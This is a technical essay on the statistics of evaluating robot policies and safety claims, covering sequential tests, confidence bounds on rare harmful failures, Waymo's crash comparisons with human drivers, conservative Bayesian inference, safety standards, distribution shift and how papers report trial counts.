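Early stopping works particularly well for deciding which of two policies is better, because a large difference becomes clear quickly. Snyder and colleagues developed STEP, a test for pass-or-fail results. The tester chooses the maximum number of trials in advance, and STEP spreads the permitted 5% error evenly over them. For each number of trials, a computer works out which pairs of success counts are different enough to justify stopping.

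In a towel-folding task, an early version of a policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. Applied to these existing results, STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each version. With a maximum of 500 trials instead of 50, it would have stopped after 23, so allowing for a longer test adds few trials when the difference is large.

Small differences between policies still take many trials to detect. When two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, neither STEP nor the two older sequential tests showed which was better. If those were the true success rates, the tester would have to plan for up to 500 trials of each policy. In simulated comparisons on three other tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 and 578 for the older tests. The headline saving of 32% is relative to the slower of these two, not to a test with a fixed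 number of trials.

*Beyond Binary Success* extends early stopping to graded scores, such as the share of subtasks the robot completes. Its test, N-SCORE, also uses imaginary capital. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the capital by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the capital doesn't grow on average, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the new policy is better.

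The table compares the total number of trials for ten tasks, five on physical robots and five in simulation. Comparisons that remained undecided are counted at their full planned number of trials.

| Tasks | Planned trials | STEP, pass or fail | N-SCORE, graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five on hardware | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Five in simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

N-SCORE saved 43% of the planned hardware trials and 70% of the simulated ones. These percentages depend on how many trials were planned, and the choice of 50 hardware trials per policy and task was arbitrary. Most of the gain over STEP came from the graded scores. With the same scores, an older betting method needed only 260 hardware trials, fewer than N-SCORE. On a separate set of crowd-sourced robot trials, however, N-SCORE distinguished all four policies with 1,419 trials, while the older method used 1,881 and did not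 distinguish two of them from each other.

Ranking five policies means comparing ten pairs, so a Bonferroni correction that limits the overall error rate to 5% would allow each comparison only 0.5%. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) also divides the permitted error among the pairs, but once the test has decided a pair, it reassigns that pair's share to the remaining pairs. The initial division can be based on simulated results, with larger shares for pairs that look easy to separate. A poor simulator makes the test slower but doesn't raise its error rate. The method needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than existing methods with the same guarantee.

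These tests show which policy is better, but they don't estimate how often either one fails. With graded scores, the policy with the higher average may fail more often. Suppose a task has six subtasks. Policy A completes all six in 60% of trials and none in the rest, so its average score is 0.60 and its failure rate is 40%. Policy B completes exactly five of the six in every trial, so its average score is 0.83 and its failure rate is 100%. N-SCORE would correctly rank B above A on average score.

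A team that also needs a failure rate should record whether each trial passed or failed, as well as its score. It can then calculate a confidence sequence for the winner's failure rate from the same trials, or run a fixed number of new trials with the winner and use an ordinary confidence interval.

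## When does an interval support a safety claim?

A confidence interval supports a claim that harmful failures are rarer than some target only if the upper bound on their rate is below the target. If the lower bound is above the target, the trials refute the claim. If the interval contains the target, the trials neither support nor refute the claim, even if the observed rate is below the target.

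Suppose a company wants to claim that its cup robot breaks something or hurts someone in fewer than 1 in 10,000 deliveries. The table shows what the company could conclude after 50,000 independent deliveries. All rates are per 10,000 deliveries, and all bounds are one-sided 95% bounds.

| Harmful failures | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | supported |
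| 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.95 | supported |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 1.26 | undecided |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.94 | 3.14 | undecided |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.09 | 3.39 | refuted |

The observed rate is less than half the target with two harmful failures and nearly double it with nine, but in both cases the true rate could be on the other side of the target. A regulator that requires evidence of safety would keep the robot off the market in either case, while one that requires evidence of danger before removing a robot would let it stay.

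### One harmful failure in 10,000

The shortest test that can support the claim is about 30,000 deliveries without harm, by the rule of three. At one minute each, they take 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous operation. A robot can fail to deliver hundreds of cups and still pass, as long as none of those failures causes harm.

A robot that causes harm in 1 in 50,000 deliveries, one-fifth of the target rate, has only a 55% chance of passing this test. It has a 74% chance of passing the longer test in the table, which allows one incident in 50,000 deliveries.

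The company also has to detect harmful failures, probably through sensors and customer complaints, since nobody watches 30,000 deliveries closely. If these catch only 80% of harmful failures, the rate of detected failures is 0.8 times the true rate, and the company needs about 37,400 deliveries without a detected one, rather than 30,000. The deliveries must also be independent, so 30,000 of them in a single kitchen would show little about other kitchens.

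### From one robot to a fleet

The expected number of harmful failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of tasks. A company with 1,000 robots that each make 100 deliveries a day makes 100,000 deliveries a day. At the target rate of 1 in 10,000, it should expect ten harmful failures a day, or 3,650 a year. Each severity of harm needs its own target and count, because a company might accept ten chipped cups a day but should not accept ten scalded children.

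A company can also start from the number of events it would accept and work back to a target rate. For this fleet, at most one serious injury a year means at most 1 in 36.5 million deliveries. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 109 million deliveries without a serious injury, which is three years of the whole fleet's work. It takes three years for a fleet of any size, because a larger fleet collects evidence faster but needs a proportionally lower rate. No company can collect that evidence before it deploys the fleet.

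### The evidence from driving

Driving has more data than any other use of autonomous machines. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Demonstrating a rate 20% below the human one would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public started using the cars.

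Ten years later, Waymo's robotaxis have almost covered the first of those distances, though mostly while carrying passengers. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. Its public data hub compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the reports of every crash involving a highly automated vehicle from July 2021 to December 2024. They kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and combined Waymo's with its published mileage of about 50 million miles.

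| Study and severity | Waymo crashes | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all reportable crashes | 64 | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues, non-fatal injury | 14 | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| Waymo, any injury | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo, any airbag deployed | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

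The hub's text gives reductions and differences rather than counts, but together they imply the counts in the table. Waymo's intervals are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as known. This assumption makes little difference because the human data cover billions of miles. All five intervals exclude zero by a wide margin. The serious-injury result is convincing with only three crashes because human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

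Some of the narrower comparisons remain undecided. Three of the 64 crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study involved a cyclist, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in roughly 556,000 miles. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate there runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, which includes the human rate of 3.5.

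The data are also too limited to show whether Waymo's fatal crash rate is below that of human drivers. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, and Teoh and colleagues give a ratio of zero without an interval. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate is therefore 2.7 times the human rate. Over 271.3 million miles, the human rate would produce about six, so the bound would be below the human rate only if Waymo had been involved in at most one fatal crash. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small.

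Showing that a system is dangerous takes far fewer miles than showing that one is safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. They estimated its crash rate at about one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. If a car with that system had three crashes in its first 1,000 miles, the lower end of the confidence interval for its crash rate would be more than 200 times the human rate. Because driving systems differ, Waymo's record is evidence only about Waymo's cars.

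### Is the human driver the right target?

The intervals in these comparisons account for chance variation in the number of crashes, but not for the researchers' choices about which crashes to count and which human drivers to compare with. These choices can affect the results more than chance variation does.

Self-driving companies have to report minor contacts that people never mention to the police. Of the 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in their sample, Teoh and colleagues judged 25 to be reportable and 39 to be possibly reportable. They cautiously counted both groups, which put Waymo's crash rate at 0.32 times the human rate. Counting only the definite 25 would lower that ratio to 0.12, and counting all 372 would raise it to 1.8, though that would be unfair to Waymo. The result therefore depends heavily on how crashes are coded, and the published interval, 0.25 to 0.40, assumes that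 the 64 counted are the right ones.

Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. The hub raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is below the interval of 79% to 85%. The 32% estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that local reporting may differ. Waymo (2025) removed police-reported crashes from the hub's main display partly because Californian police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain why Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco.

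The choice of streets changes the human rate as well. For San Francisco, the hub uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The hub's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy areas where Waymo drives most, whereas Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. They had no mileage data by speed limit, although 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

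An even simpler mistake is to compare rates that use different units. According to the hub, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make its cars look about 1.7 times as bad as they are.

A driverless car may also be empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with an occupied one. Empty cars therefore explain part of the reduction in injuries. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by a similar amount.

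Another objection is that the average human driver sets too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's headline calls the human bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans' doesn't make a vehicle safe, but they consider it legitimate to compare vehicles with people as they actually drive. In the available insurance data, limiting the comparison to the newest, better-equipped human-driven vehicles makes little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's property-damage claims over 25.3 million miles were 88% lower than those of all human-driven vehicles and 86% lower than those of the newest ones. For bodily injury, the reductions were 92% and 90%. There is no comparable figure for sober,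 attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

The average driver's injury rate is a reasonable target for a service that replaces average rides in these cities, and Waymo's rate is clearly below it. The cup robot has no such benchmark, because police don't record how often people break cups or scald a child while carrying tea. Its makers therefore have to choose a target and justify it.

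### Failure rates too low to test

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone cannot establish the failure rates demanded of the most critical software. Their main example was a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which regulators associate with catastrophic failures in civil aircraft. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes three billion failure-free hours of operation, or about 340,000 years.

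Their argument doesn't depend on insisting on 95%. An observer with almost no prior knowledge who sees a system run for t hours without failing should give it only about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. The same holds for tasks. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the probability of no failures in the next m tasks after n clean ones is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

which is almost exactly one half when m equals n. After 30,000 deliveries without harm, the cup robot has an even chance of completing 30,000 more. The fleet of 1,000 robots makes that many in about seven hours.

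Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. Models of how software improves as engineers fix faults can extrapolate only a little beyond the testing. Experience with earlier products helps only if the new one is similar enough, and nobody can verify that to the required precision. Running several independently written programs and comparing their outputs catches some errors, but the programs may fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. They recommended designing systems so that nobody has to rely on such extreme claims about software.

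A designer can follow this advice by adding a separate protective device to the robot. Suppose the learned policy makes a dangerous movement in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks, and a force limiter fails to stop at most 1 in 100 such movements. Harm then occurs in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks. To show both bounds at once with 95% confidence, the tester can use the Bonferroni correction, which requires about 3,700 tasks without a dangerous movement and 370 stops without a failure. Testing the complete system directly would take about 300,000 tasks without harm. But the limiter test has to use the kinds of dangerous movement that the policy makes. If it uses a standard push against a padded block, and the policy's dangerous movements are fast swings, the limiter may fail much more often in use than in the test.

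### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and Strigini helped to develop with several colleagues, is a reply to their own argument. It lets an assessor use evidence from outside the tests without specifying a complete prior. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate of harmful failures is at most 1 in 100,000", and the method uses the least favourable prior that agrees with it.

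Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n clean tasks, the least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly ε, the rate in that range that is least likely to produce a clean run. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a clean run is most likely among the rates that are too high. Bayes' rule then gives a confidence of at least

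θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

that the failure rate is at most p. The table shows how many clean tasks raise this to 95% when p is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand needs about a quarter of the 30,000 tasks that the ordinary bound requires. One who is 50% confident needs slightly more than 30,000, because the least favourable prior is so pessimistic.

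The method is most useful for predicting long operation. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the robot can never cause a particular kind of harm, perhaps because its motors are too weak, and assumes nothing about the failure rate if that is wrong. After n clean tasks, the next n will also be clean with probability at least 97.4%, and the next 10n with probability at least 92.7%. With the uniform prior, these figures are 50% and 9%. The probability stays at or above 90% however long the robot works, because clean tasks can only increase the assessor's initial 90% confidence that harm is impossible.

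The safety claim then depends on justifying the 90% with evidence other than the clean tasks, or the assessor would count those tasks twice. A calculation of the highest force that a motor can produce could justify it. Having 90% confidence that a learned grasping policy fails harmfully less than once in 100,000 tasks seems much harder to justify, because engineers can't inspect such a policy the way they inspect a circuit. The method also makes the usual assumptions that tasks are independent, that the failure rate is constant and that the test conditions match those in use.

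After a single harmful failure, the guaranteed confidence that the true rate is below the target falls to zero. This happens because the assessor's statement allows a failure rate of exactly zero, so the least favourable prior can put all of θ there, and the failure rules that rate out. Zhao and colleagues (2020), who applied the method to self-driving cars, avoid this by also assuming a smallest credible failure rate, which the assessor must then justify.

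For a home robot with a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the ordinary bound is the better choice because running 30,000 test tasks is feasible and the result doesn't depend on anyone's prior. Conservative Bayesian inference is useful for failure-rate targets too low to verify by testing, if the assessor's initial confidence is based on physics or a simple protective device.

### What safety standards ask for

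Safety standards for robots mostly regulate protective functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, and rely on calculation more than on statistical testing. They don't prescribe a number of trials for a learned policy. The edition of a standard matters because companies and regulators often refer to a particular one.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For functions in continuous use, the least demanding level requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which would take 300,000 hours of testing without failure to show with 95% confidence. The most demanding level requires fewer than 10⁻⁸, which would take 300 million hours. The standard lists statistical testing among its recommended techniques for software, and an informative annex in its seventh part explains how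 to infer a failure rate from a record without failures. The annex uses the same formula as the zero-failure bound. It requires that the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in use, that runs are independent and that no failure goes undetected.

ISO 13849-1 (fourth edition, 2023) sets performance levels from a to e for the safety functions of machinery. Level d means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ by testing would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years on one machine. Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate from component failure data, the amount of redundancy and the share of faults that the system detects. This works for relays and brakes, which wear out in known ways, but there are no comparable failure data for the parts of a neural network.

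ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, uses these performance levels. Its 2011 edition required level d for safety functions by default, while the 2025 edition sets requirements for individual functions. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, for personal care robots, also applies performance levels to protective functions. A robot whose learned policy drops one cup in ten can meet such requirements, as long as its separate stopping and force-limiting functions meet their levels.

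For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) comes closest to requiring the kind of bound discussed here. It covers harm from systems that work as designed but misjudge a situation, a typical failure for learned systems. Developers must choose their own criterion for acceptable risk and derive a validation target from it, such as a number of hours or kilometres of driving. The annexes describe statistical methods for deriving the target. Readers can therefore learn little about the failure rate from a claim of compliance unless the developer also publishes the criterion and the evidence.

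### When conditions change

A confidence interval applies only to the conditions that the trials sampled. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters for robot policies that follow written instructions. It started from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks whose test scenes are nearly identical to the training scenes, and changed the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instructions, the tasks or the surroundings. Three policies that succeeded in more than 90% of standard episodes failed almost completely under some of these changes, with success rates as low as 0.0%.

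Moving the objects was among the most damaging changes. On one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes after the objects were moved, while the other two policies, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded. The policies seemed to have memorised movements. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, a policy still reached for where it had been. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the policy still carried out the original task.

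Zhou and colleagues ran 50 episodes per task, or 500 for a group of ten tasks. If a policy fails in 25 of the 500, the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate is 3.4% to 7.3%. No interval calculated from the standard tests could have predicted the failure rate of 100% after some changes.

Later results also show performance falling when conditions change, but less sharply. For example, the eight policies that Cui and colleagues tested in 2026 still succeeded about three-quarters of the time after moderate hardware changes. The loss depends on the policy and the change, so testers can't apply a standard correction to results from the original conditions.

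### Bounding the effect of a shift

If the customer's conditions are the same as the tester's but occur in different proportions, the tester can reweight the results. Suppose 10% of 300 test deliveries involve wine glasses and the rest involve mugs, but a restaurant will use the robot for equal numbers of each. The tester calculates the two failure rates separately and averages them. If the two rates are similar, the average is only as precise as a failure rate from 108 trials without reweighting, because the 30 wine-glass trials count for half of it. The interval becomes about 1.7 times as wide.

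Often the tester doesn't know the customer's proportions but can limit how different they are. If no condition is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the tests. Conditions missing from the tests need a different limit. If they make up a share δ of tasks in use, and the upper bound for the tested conditions is U, then the failure rate in use is at most

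(1 − δ)U + δ,

since in the worst case every task under untested conditions ends in harm. The table applies both limits to the cup robot's 30,000 clean deliveries.

| Assumption about the customer's conditions | Upper bound per 10,000 deliveries |
|---|---|
| Same mix as in the tests | 1 |
| No condition more than twice as common | 2 |
| No condition more than ten times as common | 10 |
| Same mix, except for 0.1% of tasks in untested conditions | 11 |
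| Same mix, except for 1% of tasks in untested conditions | 101 |
| No assumption | 10,000 |

If 1% of deliveries take place in untested conditions, the bound is 100 per 10,000, which is 100 times the target. More trials in the old conditions hardly help, because even a perfect record there cannot bring the bound below that. The tester can improve it only by testing in the new conditions or by showing that the robot rarely causes harm in them.

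Another approach is to keep the robot out of untested conditions. Waymo limits its cars to particular areas, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see a limitation in the company's data because the cars drive only on urban roads that it has mapped in advance. The restriction also makes the data more relevant, because the cars are tested and used on the same kinds of road. If the cup robot could recognise 90% of the deliveries in untested conditions and decline them safely, the share of deliveries it made in those conditions would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the bound would fall from 101 to 11. However, declining is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping immediately can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person.

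### Software updates

An update changes the robot, so earlier trials no longer describe the one in use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that evidence for one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change. On the strictest reading, the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero each time the policy is retrained.

Even Waymo would struggle to meet this rule. It reported driving more than 4 million miles a week when its total was about 170 million. At that pace, a new release would need about three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash before the upper bound on its rate fell below the human rate. For fatal crashes, it would need about eight months without one, based on the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' study. A company that updates its software every few weeks would replace each release before it could pass the fatal-crash test.

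Waymo's published comparisons instead pool all its software and hardware releases. This is reasonable for judging the service's effect on road safety so far, but the average could conceal a bad release. If one release accounted for 5% of the miles and crashed at the human rate while the others stayed 82% below it, the pooled reduction would still be 78%. Waymo says it judges each release with a separate safety process before using it, and treats the crash record as later confirmation.

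Some evidence suggests that the benefit has lasted through successive releases. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) found a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections over the first 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. The hub gives the same reduction for 271.3 million miles, more than three-quarters of which were driven later.

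A robot team can sometimes keep part of its old evidence by finding out which tasks the update affects. Suppose it replays the recordings of its 30,000 clean deliveries through the old and new versions, and the movements differ in 2% of them. The new version's rate of harmful failures is then at most the old version's overall rate plus 2% of its own rate in the affected tasks. If 3,000 new trials of affected tasks are also clean, splitting the permitted error between the two bounds gives

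1.23 + 0.02 × 12.3 = 1.5 harmful failures per 10,000 deliveries.

This is above the target of 1, but a team that started with 50,000 clean deliveries would get a bound of just under 1. Either way, the update needs 3,000 new trials instead of 30,000. The calculation treats the 2% as exact and assumes that the new version behaves like the old one whenever their movements match on the recordings. The second assumption is risky for a robot, because a recording can't show how the scene would have changed in response to a slightly different movement. The team can check it by running some of the supposedly unaffected tasks on the real robot, and should discard the old trials if the two versions behave differently on those tasks.

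## What should a published failure rate state?

Readers can't calculate a confidence interval for a failure rate without knowing the number of trials. They also need to know what the tester counted as a failure, which trials the tester left out and which version of the robot was running. Many robotics papers omit even the number of trials.

### Current practice

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers about robots that learn to handle objects with multi-fingered hands. Of the 89 papers that report tests on a physical robot, 70 give the number of trials and 19 do not. The other 24 papers report no physical tests.

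Of the 70 papers, 39 give a count for each task or condition, 24 give only a grand total, and 7 give a number whose basis is unclear. Among the 39, the median is 15 trials and the most common is 10. If a robot fails in 3 of 15 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate runs from 7% to 45%. Papers from 2025 onwards are slightly more likely to state a count than earlier ones, but the number of trials has not grown since 2024.

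The survey probably understates how many papers report a count. Its database had room for only one number per paper, so a paper with a separate count for each task could be recorded as having none. Abuelsamen rechecked the notes on 34 papers recorded that way and found counts for 15 of them, which raised the total from 55 to 70. The notes were written with help from a language model, and the recheck would have missed any count they left out. The survey also includes two-fingered grippers only for comparison, so its figures may not hold for the many studies that use them.

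Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, notes that nobody can reconstruct a missing trial count or error bar from a headline score. Raw counts avoid this problem. Bagaria, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rho*, tested whether extra training on a particular type of robot helped it insert a plug. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials without the extra training and in 26 of 30 after two rounds. From these counts, anyone can calculate 95% Wilson intervals for the failure rate of 25% to 58% without the extra training and 5% to 30% after it.

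Some papers from 2026 report uncertainty. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (Xu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) plots Bayesian posterior distributions for success rates from 1,250 hardware trials on five two-armed tasks. Telrandhe and Sharma report Wilson intervals.

The number after a ± sign may be a standard deviation rather than a confidence interval. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the standard deviation over repeated evaluations of one saved policy. This measures how much single evaluations vary, so it doesn't shrink as the tester runs more of them. A perfect record appears as 100.0 ± 0.0, which could mislead readers in the same way as a zero-width Wald interval.

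*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives success rates with standard errors, but when a policy never succeeds, it gives half of the 95% upper bound on the success rate, plus or minus the same amount. This avoids claiming certainty, but it can put policies in the wrong order. With 190 trials, no successes appears as 0.8 ± 0.8 percent, while one success appears as 0.5 ± 0.5 percent. Printing "0/190" and "1/190" beside the rates would prevent the confusion.

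### How many trials the protocols require

The main published protocols differ in purpose. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mostly want to keep the tester's hopes from affecting the result. As Abuelsamen summarises their advice, the tester writes the success criterion before the first run, restores each starting scene by matching it to an overlaid image, and has someone else score the runs. When comparing policies, the tester alternates them within a session without knowing which one is running. The tester publishes counts rather than percentages.

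This procedure sets no minimum number of trials. The pancake-flipping example had so few that the policy with the lower observed success rate still had an 11% chance of being better. According to Abuelsamen, ten times as many trials with the same two success rates would have been enough to distinguish the policies.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, reports 50 hardware trials for every combination of task, policy and condition, about 1,800 in total. The trials were blind and in random order. Xu and colleagues, some of whom work at the same institute, explain that a random order helps wear, lighting and the operator's attention affect all the policies about equally. They run every policy from one starting arrangement before moving to the next for the same reason.

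Abuelsamen notes that the Toyota team chose 50 trials without deriving that number. The team also deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, because differences between policies are most informative there. It acknowledges that it could have raised or lowered the rates by changing how much the starting positions varied. The rates are therefore good evidence about which policy is better, but not about how often a robot would fail in someone's kitchen.

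Abuelsamen's own proposal is to run 100 trials. This is rounded up from 93, which is enough to give a 95% Wilson interval a half-width of ten percentage points when the robot fails half the time, the rate at which the interval is widest. The table compares several trial counts, with times based on 1.7 minutes per trial. That was the pace of AutoEval, an automated test station that completed about 850 trials with a small robot arm in 24 hours.

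| Where the number comes from | Trials per condition | Largest 95% half-width | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest count in the survey | 10 | 26 points | 17 min |
| Median count in the survey | 15 | 23 points | 25 min |
| Bagaria and colleagues | 30 | 17 points | 51 min |
| Toyota study | 50 | 13 points | 1 h 25 min |
| Abuelsamen's proposal | 100 | 10 points | 2 h 49 min |
| A five-point half-width | 381 | 5 points | 10 h 45 min |

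Running enough trials for one condition is practical, but studies usually test many. Abuelsamen estimates that comparing two policies on three tasks, with both familiar and unfamiliar objects, would take 942 trials. At one minute each, that is about 16 hours, excluding repairs and scoring. The same trials would probably take several days on a tendon-driven hand. People's time can be a tighter limit than the robot's. One evaluation of a general-purpose policy took over 2,500 trials and more than 100 hours of human work at three institutions.

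Nobody has run Abuelsamen's full protocol yet. A hundred trials give a confidence interval with a half-width of ten percentage points only if the trials are independent. The cup robot's 100 trials with ten objects gave about as much information as 27 independent trials. For claims about unfamiliar objects, Abuelsamen accounts for this by asking for about 93 objects instead of 93 trials.

Ten points is also too coarse for a fairly reliable robot. After 5 failures in 100 trials, the Wilson interval is 2.2% to 11.2%, so the true failure rate could be more than twice the observed rate. A sensible compromise is to follow Kress-Gazit and colleagues' procedure and choose the number of trials to suit the claim. For example, supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 independent trials without a failure.

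### Discarded trials and rescues

An interval treats the counts as correct, so it can't reveal that the tester's choices have lowered the observed failure rate.

Suppose the cup robot fails in 10 of 50 trials, and the tester discards five of the failures, blaming the camera. The published rate is then 5/45, or 11%, instead of 20%, and its Wilson interval is 5% to 23%. With ten times as many trials and the same share of failures discarded, the interval would be 9% to 14%, which excludes the 20% actually observed. Camera faults count towards the robot's failure rate if customers will have the same camera.

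Some exclusions are reasonable, such as a power cut before the robot moves. The tester should list the acceptable reasons in advance and apply them without knowing how the trial ended. Publishing the number of excluded trials lets readers check how much they matter. Here, the failure rate is 10% if all five excluded trials count as successes and 20% if they all count as failures.

Rescues cause a similar problem. Suppose that, in 50 trials, the robot fails five without help and completes another six after an operator nudges the cup back into reach. The failure rate is 10% if the rescued trials count as successes and 22% if they count as failures. The correct figure here is 22%, because the criterion rules out human help. But an operator may step in when the robot would have recovered alone, so 22% could be too high for an unsupervised robot. Pei recommends recording interventions and damage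 alongside the outcome, which would let readers calculate both rates.

The decision to end a trial can change the result. In the Toyota study, operators decided when to stop physical trials, while the simulator stopped at a fixed time. The policies turned a mug the right way up more often on the physical robot than in simulation. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the physical trials, the physical success rate fell to a similarly low level.

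### Choosing the best of several versions

Training a policy produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions saved at different points in training. Teams often test several and keep the best. If they then publish the failure rate from that same test, it will usually be too low, because the chosen checkpoint probably did well partly by luck.

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 20%, and the team tests each one 20 times. The lowest of the ten observed failure rates will average 7.4%. In 11% of such campaigns, at least one checkpoint won't fail at all, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate will be 13.9%, well below the true rate. For a single checkpoint chosen in advance, this would happen in 1.2% of campaigns.

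The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one set of trials and measure its failure rate with another. Zhu and colleagues, for example, chose their policy by its success rate on validation trials and reserved a separate benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, for evaluation. If new trials are too expensive, the team can apply a Bonferroni correction for all ten checkpoints. After 20 trials without failure, this raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 13.9% to 23.3%.

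The same problem arises when a paper highlights its best task or condition. In Abuelsamen's example, measuring twelve methods in seven ways produces 84 intervals. About four of these 95% intervals would miss the true value even if every test were perfect. Readers can allow for this only if the paper reports all 84.

An interval for one checkpoint is of little use for judging the training method. The Toyota team warns that its posterior distributions don't account for randomness in training, so training the same policy again could give a different failure rate. This matters to a laboratory that wants to repeat the method, though not to someone who buys that exact checkpoint.

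### Scoring errors

People and software can both score trials wrongly. The Toyota team had people fill in a checklist for each physical trial, and set up a quality-assurance process to measure how reliable the checklists were. Blind scoring prevents favouritism between policies, but blind scorers can still make mistakes, such as missing a cracked cup.

Automatic scoring can count a trial as a success when most people would call it a failure. In one episode of Yang, Dagli and colleagues' *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, a robot put an orange that it was not supposed to move in a bin. The episode still counted as a success because the intended objects were in the right place at the end. *RoboLab* records such mistakes separately, so readers can apply a stricter criterion.

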